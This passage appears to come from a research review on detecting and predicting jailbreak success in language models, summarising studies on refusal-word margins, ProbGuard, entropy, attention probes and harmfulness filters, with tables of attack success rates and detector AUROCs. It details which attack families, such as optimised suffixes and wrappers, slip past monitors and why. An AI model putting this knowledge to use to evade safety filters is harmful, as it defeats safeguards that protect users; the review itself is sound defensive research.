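| Gemma | 33.3% to 11.7% | 18.3%, unchanged | 38.3% to 0.0% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks. If the researchers applied it as defined, the margin must have dipped below zero within five steps in all 41 replies, even though the model then complied. Those attacks and the suffix attack on Mistral account for 73 of the 94 successes that remained.

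Under the suffix attack, the rule halted 41 of the 46 successes against Qwen, but this large drop isn't evidence of good prediction. The first refusal-led step barely separated successes from failures (AUROC 0.519), so the rule probably halted most of the failures too. Halting failures doesn't change the success rate in this test, because it only replaces one refusal with another.

Refusing every request would bring attack success to zero, so the rule's value depends on how it treats harmless requests. Park and colleagues report no false alarms on plain harmless requests, but the rule halted 46.0% of replies to harmless requests placed inside attack wrappers.

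The result on plain requests is puzzling. An ordinary helpful answer contains no refusal, so refusal words presumably never take the lead. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat such replies as having the latest possible crossing. If the same treatment applies here, the rule should halt most helpful answers, because it halts replies that cross late.

This has two possible explanations. The margin may drop below zero within five steps in every ordinary answer. It can be negative without any refusal because it is only a difference between average logits. Or the rule may exempt replies that never cross, in which case it would also miss any jailbreak in which refusal words never lead. The paper leaves this unclear because its appendix on the rule gives only the condition that the crossing must come after step five.

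Park and colleagues then added a gate that allows a halt only if the margin before the reply is below 6.3. False alarms on wrapped harmless requests fell from 46.0% to 12.6%, but the rule also prevented fewer attacks, lowering their success rate by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

The gate removed every such false alarm on Qwen and Gemma, but on Mistral it only reduced their rate from 45.6% to 44.4%, probably because all four models shared one cutoff. Mistral's average margin on wrapped harmless requests was between 3.1 and 5.3, below the cutoff, so the gate rarely blocked a halt. Qwen's average margin was above 12. Park and colleagues present the rule as a way to study their scores, not as a complete defence.

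### Estimating the risk after ten tokens

Huang and colleagues train ProbGuard, a separate language model, to estimate the probability that a reply will turn out unsafe, given how it has begun. The main version has 8 billion parameters. ProbGuard reads the user's prompt and the next-token distributions that the protected model produced at the start of its reply, usually over ten steps.

At each step, ProbGuard keeps the 50 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Different models divide text differently, so it converts each candidate into its own tokens. It then looks up the embedding of each candidate, which is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a language model, and calculates a weighted average:

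zᵢ = Σⱼ p̄ᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

Here p̄ᵢⱼ is the rescaled probability of candidate j at step i, and eᵢⱼ is its embedding. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" has 0.1, the average is close to the embedding of "Sorry" but shifted slightly toward that of "Sure". ProbGuard doesn't need a hand-picked lexicon because it learns from training examples which mixtures of words tend to lead to unsafe replies.

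The training target is the estimate described earlier, the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge labels unsafe. Huang and colleagues measure the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the target C̃ and the prediction Ĉ:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (C̃ᵢ − Ĉᵢ)²

If 12 of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the target is 0.75, and a prediction of 0.65 adds 0.01 to the sum. The sum is zero when every prediction matches its target.

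Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with three sets of prompts. Its Brier score after ten steps ranged from 0.0043 to 0.0690 and averaged 0.029. The best alternative, a monitor called Qwen3Guard-stream that reads the text as it appears, averaged 0.142. For Qwen3-8B on the PKU prompts, ProbGuard scored 0.0141, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.12, some of which is sampling error in the target itself.

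The comparison favours ProbGuard somewhat, because it was trained to predict these particular targets, whereas many of the alternatives normally decide only whether a text is safe. The lowest error came from Gemma-2-9B, where Qwen3Guard-stream also did well, with an error of 0.0101 on the same dataset. Nearly all the targets there may have been close to zero, which would make them easy to predict.

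Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop replies from Qwen3-8B after ten steps. They tried six attack methods on two sets of 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.4% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.75% |
| ProbGuard, 4 billion parameters | 1.0% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% |

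ProbGuard stopped nearly all the successful attacks in this test, but every request was harmful, so the results don't measure how many harmless replies it would also stop. Huang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate on benign requests. They chose the cutoffs on a separate dataset, which avoids fitting them to these attacks but doesn't establish the false-alarm rate.

#### Do the probabilities add anything to the words?

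ProbGuard reads the prompt as well as the distributions, so its accuracy doesn't measure what the distributions reveal by themselves. The most informative check replaces the distributions with the tokens the model actually wrote, still alongside the prompt. Using the PKU dataset, Huang and colleagues compared Brier scores for the two kinds of input:

| Protected model | Written tokens | Distributions |
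|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0159 | 0.0141 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0286 | 0.0227 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0055 | 0.0043 |

The distributions lowered the error by about 11% for Qwen and a little over 20% for the other two models. On Qwen, however, the written tokens had a lower expected calibration error, at 0.0179 compared with 0.0249 for the distributions. This second measure groups similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its average target.

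Most of the useful information seems to be available from the prompt and the words of the reply. The comparison doesn't include ProbGuard with the prompt alone, which would show how much the reply's words or token scores contribute. Reading further into the reply helped only slightly, with the Brier score for Qwen falling from 0.0174 after five steps to 0.0157 after 20.

### Detectors that compare attacks with ordinary requests

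Several other detectors also use early token probabilities, but their tests compare jailbreak prompts with ordinary prompts, not successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, take the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions. They feed the negative logarithms of these 250 probabilities into a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two groups of examples.

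Candogan and colleagues describe the method as predicting whether the output will be harmful, but they tested it only on attacks that had already succeeded and harmless prompts from two public datasets. Since every attack in these data produced a harmful reply and no other prompt did, a classifier that only recognised attack wrappers would do as well as one that predicted compliance. The study is therefore evidence that early probabilities can reveal attacks, but without failed attacks it can't test whether they predict success.

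Candogan and colleagues observed that entropy at the first token was higher for attacked prompts. Benign prompts usually left one or two likely candidates for that token, while attacked prompts left more. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses a similar difference, flagging a prompt when the model's confidence in its first token falls below a threshold.

The method widens the gap by placing a short affirmative instruction before the user's request and dividing the logits by a temperature. In the three-token example at the start of this report, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. This makes it easier to compare prompts whose first token would otherwise have a probability close to 1. Like the method of Candogan and colleagues, this method separates jailbreak prompts from benign ones, but that doesn't show it can separate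 successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

#### Entropy over ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, measure uncertainty over the first ten tokens of the reply. They take the negative log-probability of each token the model chose and weight it by the token's importance. To estimate importance, they remove the token and measure how much the sentence's meaning changes. The score is

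score = Σ (−ln pᵢ) × wᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. An improbable word that matters to the sentence therefore raises the score more than an improbable filler word.

They tested 50 prompts of each kind on eight models. The first three columns below give the average score over the middle half of each group:

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreak success |
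|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

On the first three models, the score clearly separates jailbreaks from the other prompts. But almost all of those jailbreaks succeeded, so there were too few failures to show whether the score predicts the outcome. Most jailbreaks also succeeded on Vicuna, but their scores were low, which Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute to Vicuna's weak safety training. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak and its scores were low, as one would expect from confident refusals. But this is a difference between models, so it doesn't show whether the score predicts which attempts succeed on a single model.

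Another problem is that the success labels come from a keyword search of the same ten tokens used to compute the score. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the cutoff at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so the detector flags about a quarter of those prompts by design. On Llama 3 8B, it caught every successful attack, but 28% of the prompts it flagged were not successful attacks. On Llama 3.2 3B, it caught 98% of the successful attacks, and 47% of its flags were wrong.

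Park and colleagues tested entropy as a predictor of success more directly. On 60 harmful requests to Llama, entropy predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.898, close to the margin's 0.932. The sample contained few successes, so this is weak support for using entropy on Llama. The result for Qwen under suffix attacks shows that entropy doesn't work everywhere.

#### Entropy inside the model

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) looks at entropy before the final layer, so it requires internal access as well as output probabilities. It follows the uncertainty of token predictions across positions and uses Kendall's τ to measure whether this uncertainty tends to rise or fall. For each pair of positions, τ records whether the later entropy is higher or lower:

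τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

For entropies of 1, 2, 4 and 3, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

The study found that these trends consistently separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones, while the overall level of entropy was a comparatively weak signal. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a jailbreak prompt and a benign prompt had similar average entropy, but only the jailbreak showed a pronounced trend. These results again concern detecting attack prompts and don't show which attacks would succeed.

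### Does prediction carry over to new attacks?

A score may work well on familiar attacks and fail on a new family. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using activations instead of token probabilities. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. They labelled the replies with the HarmBench classifier and trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

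Unlike the attack detectors above, these probes distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. The training and test data contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. When the test included the same attack methods as the training data, accuracy was above 80% for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained each probe without one of them and tested it on the missing attack. They used three kinds of probe, from a linear classifier to small neural networks:

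| Model | Average accuracy in the held-out test, lowest to highest of three probe types |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41–51% |

Only Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, kept most of its accuracy. The averages also appear to include one test in which no attack was held out, so the true figures for new attacks may be a little lower.

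The view that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms is based on these results. Kirch and colleagues also have causal evidence that the probes found features that affect compliance. When they used one of the neural-network probes to shift activations away from predicted success, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, averaged over the five models.

But part of the drop in accuracy could simply come from the probes having learned to recognise the attack methods in their training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe that recognises the method can use such differences to predict success, much as a token score can benefit from pooling, but this doesn't help with a method missing from its training data. Measuring the original probes' accuracy separately within each attack method would show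 how much of it came from recognising the method.

Accuracy also depends on the cutoff. A new attack might raise or lower all of a probe's outputs, causing many wrong labels even if successful attempts still rank above failed ones. An AUROC for each held-out attack would help show whether this happened, but the main results include only accuracy.

The word lists that Park and colleagues derived from finished replies, which mostly captured subject matter, transfer poorly too. Lists built and tested on the same attack family had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93, but across families the range was 0.53 to 0.73. Lists built on one model and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.82.

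Distributions may transfer better between models than these lists do. Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on token distributions from Qwen3-8B, and its errors remained low on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. Training on the written tokens instead also transferred, with somewhat larger errors. A probe trained on Qwen's activations could not be applied to the other two models because each model represents information differently.

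## Does a score that recognises harmful requests also predict successful attacks?

A score that recognises harmful requests does not necessarily predict successful attacks, and a high score may even predict failure. Luo and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, scores that were good at recognising harmful requests were lower for jailbreaks that succeeded than for those that failed.

### A test with matched prompts

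Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench and wrote each one both plainly and inside a wrapper, for a total of 400 prompts. They applied each of five wrapper families to 20 harmful and 20 harmless goals, so the wrapper did not indicate whether a request was harmful. Llama replied to the prompts under greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies.

Their main score is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while it processes a later one. A wrapper can move the place where a detector takes its reading. To keep that place fixed, the researchers inserted three artificial tokens before the user's message and measured the attention from the last position of the prompt to those tokens. A classifier trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, converted the measurements into a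 score between 0 and 1. Its training included no information about which attacks succeed. Llama generated its replies without the inserted tokens, so the measurement couldn't affect the outcomes.

The matched prompts show how wrapping affects each kind of request. Let μ₁₁ be the mean score of wrapped harmful requests, μ₁₀ of plain harmful ones, μ₀₁ of wrapped harmless ones and μ₀₀ of plain harmless ones. The difference between the two wrapper effects is

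τ = (μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) − (μ₀₁ − μ₀₀)

The effect of wrapping on the mean score of harmful requests minus its effect on that of harmless ones was −0.257, and the average of the two effects was −0.094. These figures imply that wrapping lowered the mean score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of harmless ones by about 0.03. Harmful-intent AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Harmful requests therefore scored lower on average after wrapping, even though the share that drew a harmful reply rose from 0.05 to 0.27.

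Pairing each of the 27 successes with each of the 73 failures among the wrapped harmful requests gives 1,971 pairs. The success had the higher score in only about 22% of them, so the outcome AUROC was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109–0.343). The AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252 when the researchers sampled five replies per prompt instead of using greedy decoding, and it was still 0.220 when a second judge relabelled the original replies.

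The reversal also occurred among plain harmful requests, which had no wrappers. Their outcome AUROC was even lower, at 0.128, although only five of them succeeded.

Differences between wrapper families explain part of the result. Only 15.4% of the 1,971 pairs compare two prompts from the same family, and adjusting for each family's average raised the AUROC to 0.333 (0.236–0.444). The reversal is weaker after this adjustment but still clear. Successful attacks had the lower mean score in all five families, though three of them had only two successes each.

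### Good at recognising harm, bad at predicting success

A score can separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly and still rank successful attacks below failed ones. In an invented example with five prompts, two harmless requests score 0.1 and 0.2, a successful attack scores 0.4, and two failed attacks score 0.8 and 0.9. Every harmful request scores above every harmless one, so the harmful-intent AUROC is 1. The successful attack scores below both failures, so the outcome AUROC is 0.

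A model that refuses harmful requests could easily produce this pattern. The model is likely to refuse a request that strongly activates whatever it uses to recognise harm, so successful attacks would tend to be the ones that activate it less strongly.

Two earlier studies support this account. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed that successful attacks shift a harmful prompt's activations towards those of harmless prompts. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak and found that effective ones lowered the model's perception of harm in most of the four models tested. But it found no clear relationship between the size of the drop and the effectiveness of the jailbreak.

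The matched prompts support the same conclusion. Llama refused 95 of the harmful goals when they were plain, but 23 of them succeeded when wrapped. For these 95 goals, the wrapped score had an outcome AUROC of 0.254, while the change from the plain score to the wrapped one had an AUROC of 0.421, closer to the chance level of 0.5. How harmful the final prompt looked was therefore more informative than how much the wrapper had changed the score. Luo and colleagues still treat the explanation as a hypothesis, because they didn't intervene on the model to test it.

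An AUROC of 0.220 is still informative, because reversing the order of the scores gives 1 − 0.220 = 0.780, which would be a fairly good predictor. But the reversed score works only among requests already known to be harmful. Over all the wrapped prompts, its harmful-intent AUROC would be 0.197. It would give its highest values to harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything with a low harmfulness score would mostly block ordinary users.

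### The version built from refusal words

The main score uses attention, not token probabilities. To check that the result didn't depend on the inserted tokens, Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four other internal measurements, one of which compares refusal words with agreeing words. Each had its own classifier, again trained to separate harmful prompts from safe ones:

| Measurement | Harmful-intent AUROC, plain | Harmful-intent AUROC, wrapped | Outcome AUROC, wrapped |
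|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to learned tokens (main score) | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to rare ordinary tokens | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention with nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Refusal logits | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |

All five intervals for outcome AUROC lie below 0.5. For refusal logits, the interval runs from 0.126 to 0.383.

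To compute the refusal-logit score, the researchers convert each layer's activations at the last token of the chat template into next-token logits, as in the logit lens described earlier. At each layer, they take the difference between the mean logit of eight refusal words and the mean logit of six affirmative words. A classifier then uses the differences from all layers to estimate how likely the prompt is to be harmful.

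At the last layer, the difference is close to a compliance-refusal margin with its sign reversed. But the AUROC of 0.248 was computed from the output of a classifier trained to detect harm. If that output rises as refusal words gain on affirmative ones, the low AUROC means that successful attacks show weaker evidence of an upcoming refusal, as expected if the opening tokens predict compliance. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.752.

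This reading is an inference from how the score is built. The classifier is a set of decision trees, so a high value can count toward harm at one layer and toward safety at another. Its output therefore doesn't necessarily rise steadily with refusal evidence. An outcome AUROC for the raw difference at the last layer would settle the question, but Luo and colleagues don't report one.

Some evidence suggests that it does. Park and colleagues measured the margin directly and found that higher margins usually went with success. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which inspired the refusal-logit score, also supports the inference. It studied models that accept both images and text, comparing the logits at each layer with a list of refusal tokens and flagging a prompt as unsafe when the match was strong. Jailbreak prompts had weaker matches than direct harmful requests, and their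 matches peaked in later layers. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late. These are comparisons between kinds of prompt, however, and don't show which individual attempts will work.

Unlike the adapted method, the original method by Jiang and colleagues uses a measure of similarity instead of a difference between means, and adds up the results over selected layers without training a classifier. The 0.248 is therefore not a test of their published detector. But any detector that treats strong refusal evidence as a sign of danger has the same potential weakness, because an attack that suppresses the refusal also lowers the detector's score.

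### What the reversal does to a filter

A developer might use a harmfulness score to block prompts before the model replies. Luo and colleagues tried this with the main score. They chose the cutoff on safe prompts to give a false-positive rate of 5% or 10%, checked the rate on other safe prompts, and applied the cutoff to the 100 wrapped harmful requests:

| | Target of 5% | Target of 10% |
|---|---|---|
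| False-positive rate achieved | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Failed attacks blocked | 42.5% (31 of 73) | 80.8% (59 of 73) |
| Successful attacks blocked | 14.8% (4 of 27) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |
| Successful attacks admitted | 23 | 19 |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocked 35 harmful requests, but Llama would have refused 31 of them anyway. Llama gave harmful replies to 35.4% of the 65 harmful requests that passed, up from 27% with no filter, so passing the filter was a poor sign that Llama would respond safely to a harmful request.

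The filter still reduced the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23. Blocking prompts at random with the same 5.7% false-positive rate would stop only 5.7% of successful attacks, so the filter stopped about 2.6 times as many.

The reversed ranking also explains only part of what got through. Luo and colleagues estimate that the filter would have missed 53% of the successful attacks it let through even without a wrapper. They attribute another 23% to the general drop in scores caused by wrapping, and the remaining 24% to the reversed ranking. At the 10% setting, the share due to the reversed ranking rises to 53%. A stricter filter catches more of the failed attacks, while the successful ones near the bottom of the ranking still get through.

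### Where the reversal weakens or disappears

The result varies with the target model. Luo and colleagues computed the main score separately from the internals of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, then compared each version with the replies of all three models to the same 100 wrapped requests:

| Model that supplied the score | Outcomes on Llama | Outcomes on Mistral | Outcomes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
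| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |
| Successful attacks | 27 | 70 | 10 |

No score predicted success in the expected direction on any model. The six intervals for Llama's and Qwen's outcomes lie below 0.5, while the three for Mistral's outcomes include 0.5. Mistral is a poor test of jailbreaking because it answered most of the same requests without a wrapper. Wrapping turned 14 of its failures into successes and 12 of its successes into failures. The Qwen figures are based on only 10 successes, so 0.078 is a rough estimate.

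Scores computed from one model's internals also ranked another model's outcomes in reverse order. The score may therefore measure a property of the prompt that several models represent, such as how openly harmful it looks, as well as the state of one model.

Luo and colleagues next tested seven stronger attacks on Llama, using the main score and two judges:

| Attack family | Outcome AUROC, Llama Guard 3 | Outcome AUROC, Qwen3-14B |
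|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| Evolved prompt templates | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| Branching search through rewrites | 0.310 | 0.206 |
| Search that reuses past strategies | 0.284 | 0.515 |
| Many random variations of a prompt | 0.345 | 0.536 |
| Many example conversations | 0.478 | 0.494 |
| Repeated rewriting by a second model | 0.485 | 0.425 |

The reversal is clear under both judges for suffixes and evolved templates. It is absent or very weak for example conversations, and for two other attack families it depends on the judge. Six of the 14 intervals lie wholly below 0.5 and none lies wholly above it. However, the attacks reuse many of the same goals, so the 14 results are not independent.

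A harmfulness detector can also predict success at about chance, rather than below it. When the researchers ran Llama Guard on the prompts instead of the replies, its AUROC on wrapped requests was 0.840 for harmful intent and 0.507 for outcome. On 350 adversarial prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, its outcome AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.359 for the main score. Llama Guard also labelled the outcomes, which may have raised its outcome AUROCs.

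In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors for a related problem, prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. He ran the attacks on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. These detectors are separate classifiers that read the text, so they have no direct access to the target model's tendency to refuse.

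Some internal signs of harm stay strong when an attack succeeds. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) reports that some attention heads in the middle layers of two Llama models responded at least as strongly to successful attacks as to plain harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a persona attack that weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, and a code-based attack that weakened both. A harmfulness score would be more likely to miss attacks that weaken both signals.

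*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that a harmfulness detector for diffusion language models gave a median score of 0.9984 to harmful requests that the model answered. Successful attacks therefore don't always get low scores, and the score depends on which signal the detector uses and how the attack works.

### Training a score on outcomes instead

The internal measurements do contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same attention features, this time using the outcome labels, so that it learned to separate attacks that worked from attacks that didn't. They always tested it on goals left out of its training:

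| Test | Outcome AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wrapped harmful requests | 0.930 |
| All harmful requests, plain and wrapped | 0.939 |
| Wrapper family missing from the training data | 0.875 |
| WildJailbreak prompts | 0.725 |

On the wrapped requests, a classifier trained to detect harm scored 0.220, while one trained on the same features to predict attack success scored 0.930. The model therefore contained the information needed to predict success, and the first classifier did poorly because it was trained to detect harm instead.

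A filter based on the second classifier also let fewer successful attacks through than the harmfulness filter when both blocked the same share of the wrapped harmful requests. Of the requests admitted, 6.2% drew harmful replies with the second filter, compared with 35.4% with the harmfulness filter. This comparison includes only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the second filter would block.

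Some of the 0.930 AUROC could come from recognising the wrapper, so the researchers compared the classifier with a baseline that used each family's success rate. The classifier's AUROC was 0.156 higher. With labels from the second judge, which found only 14 successes, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.883, and the researchers could no longer tell whether it did better than the baseline.

The WildJailbreak value appears to come from training and testing within that collection, so it measures performance on more natural prompts rather than transfer from the five templates. A simple classifier using only the prompts' words reached 0.651 there. The model's internals added about 0.08 (interval 0.016 to 0.139).

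The 0.875 on an unseen wrapper family seems to conflict with the results of Kirch and colleagues, whose outcome-trained probes often did worse than guessing on unseen attacks. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, but Luo and colleagues used five wrapper families, all fixed templates in ordinary language, while the 35 methods in the other study range from altered spelling to long lists of examples. Accuracy also depends on a cutoff, unlike AUROC. Most likely, outcome training carries over to similar wrappers but not to very different ones.

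The classifier trained on attack outcomes used attention, so its results don't show how well refusal logits would do with the same training. A token score's word list, layer and cutoff are better fitted to labelled outcomes, because a word list chosen to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones could rank successful attacks below failed ones.

### Thresholds fail before rankings

A score can also lose its value when the inputs change, even for the job it was trained to do. Luo and colleagues tested how well a version of their attention score recognised harmful intent in new kinds of prompt. They measured the ranking with AUROC, and the yes-or-no decisions with F1:

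F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. An F1 of 1 means the filter flags every harmful prompt and nothing else. The cutoff stayed at 0.5 throughout:

| Prompts | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.985 | 0.925 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.731 |
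| French translations | 0.778 | 0.688 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 |

On WildJailbreak, AUROC fell by 0.135 and F1 by 0.366. If every score were 0.3 lower on new prompts, for example, AUROC would stay the same, but many harmful prompts would drop below the cutoff.

F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, which differs between the collections. When the researchers gave harmful and safe prompts equal total weight and chose the cutoff again on the original data, the attention score's F1 on WildJailbreak was 0.790, close to the 0.796 from the best possible cutoff. This adjustment therefore recovered most of the F1 that the attention score had lost there. The refusal-logit score still had a larger gap between the two cutoffs, so it would need more adjustment on new inputs.

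A cutoff chosen from one set of harmless prompts can miss harmful prompts or flag too many harmless ones when applied to another collection. In one test, Luo and colleagues set the cutoff to allow false positives on 1% of safe prompts. On WildJailbreak, the false positive rate fell to 0.2% and the filter caught only 3% of the harmful prompts, while a cutoff chosen for that collection would have caught 25%. Tehabsim and colleagues set cutoffs to allow 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to messages from real users. On Llama-2-7B, one detector flagged 23.6% of the harmless messages in one collection and 20.0% in another. A simple linear probe flagged 19.8% of those in the first collection.

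Rankings also get worse when the new data differ enough from the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts from 18 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts and 0.912 when they came from a left-out dataset. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Many datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well on prompts from the training datasets by recognising which dataset each came from.

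Luo and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they encoded prompts with simple codes. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the attention score still separated them from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. But a statistic based only on character frequencies, not meaning, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the safe prompts too, the attention score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which changing the cutoff could not have fixed.

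## Do the findings hold for small models?

The published studies don't settle whether the findings hold for small models, because nearly all of them test token scores on larger ones. Park et al. and Luo et al. worked with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Huang et al. predicted the behaviour of models with 8 to 9 billion. The 0.6 billion parameters in one version of ProbGuard are those of the detector, not the model under attack. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) proposes a defence for small language models, but its layer-by-layer tests use LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

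### What researchers have measured on small models

Several of the studies described earlier include at least one small model, but each leaves out something that a test of prediction needs:

| Study | Small model | What it measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B, Gemma 2B | Effect of the refusal direction | Prediction of jailbreak success |
| Kumar and Ahuja | Gemma-2-2B | First words of refusals and successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
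| Kirch and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Prediction from activations | Token scores |
| Rubenbauer and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Entropy over ten tokens | Enough failed jailbreaks |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Probability of harmful short continuations | A score that works without a judge |

Kapoor and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They found that harmful short continuations correlated with harmful full replies in all four of their models, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so the first few tokens carry some information about compliance in at least one small model. But they relied on a second model to judge the continuations, so the result doesn't show that a list of refusal words would work as well.

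Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, studied only Llama-3.2-1B, using its activations. A search gave each of 800 harmful requests its own suffix, optimised to make an agreeable opening such as "Sure" more probable. Only 47 replies counted as harmful compliance, and 752 as refusals. If a token-level score measures the same probability that the search raises, the search could weaken the link between that score and compliance. Xu doesn't report how far the probability rose, so we can't tell whether this happened.

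Xu then averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each reply and compared them with those of known refusals and known compliant replies. On 14 compliant replies and 226 refusals held out for testing, the AUROC was 0.960. Judging by the reported accuracy and F1, the method caught 13 of the 14 compliant replies but also flagged 27 refusals, so about two in three flags were wrong. The labels came from short openings rather than full replies, and partly from a detector of refusal language, so some of the agreement between the method and the labels is circular. Xu says that predicting compliance from the prompt alone is still difficult.

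The signal was much weaker in an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) compared activations for refusals and compliant replies in this model and in Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. It measured the separation with Cohen's d, the distance between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Jailbreak wrappers lowered d from 6.78 to 3.97 in Phi and from 1.58 to 0.36 in Qwen. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.36 would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.60.

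This is consistent with the signal fading in very small models, but the two models differ in family and training as well as size. Nearly a third of Qwen's wrapped replies were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, so the labels used to calculate its figure are also unreliable.

### How often small models comply

A token score can only be tested on a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. Wang and colleagues ran the broadest survey of how small models behave, testing 63 chat models from 15 families. The models range from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and 52 of them have 4 billion or fewer. They came out between March 2023 and February 2025, so the survey doesn't cover current models.

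Wang and colleagues tested 63 models under eight conditions: plain harmful requests, human-written templates, persuasive rewrites and five ways of optimising a suffix. Attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 30 of the models (47.6%). On plain requests alone, 24 models (38.1%) gave harmful replies more than half the time, and 21 of those 24 had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

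Within a family, though, the larger models were not reliably safer:

| Family | Average success rate, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 19.9% (1B), 31.4% (3B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 36.1% (0.5B), 28.6% (1.5B), 31.9% (3B), 38.9% (7B) |
| SmolLM | 39.8% (135M), 59.9% (360M), 67.1% (1.7B) |
| H2O-Danube3 | 55.6% (500M), 52.2% (4B) |
| Gemma | 35.2% (2B), 27.2% (7B) |

Wang and colleagues list size among the factors behind vulnerability in their abstract, but conclude in their results section that training matters more. For example, a version of MiniCPM-2B trained with direct preference optimisation gave harmful replies to 45.7% of plain requests, compared with 18.6% for a version with only supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that larger models may follow instructions better, including those in a jailbreak.

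#### Newer tests disagree about size

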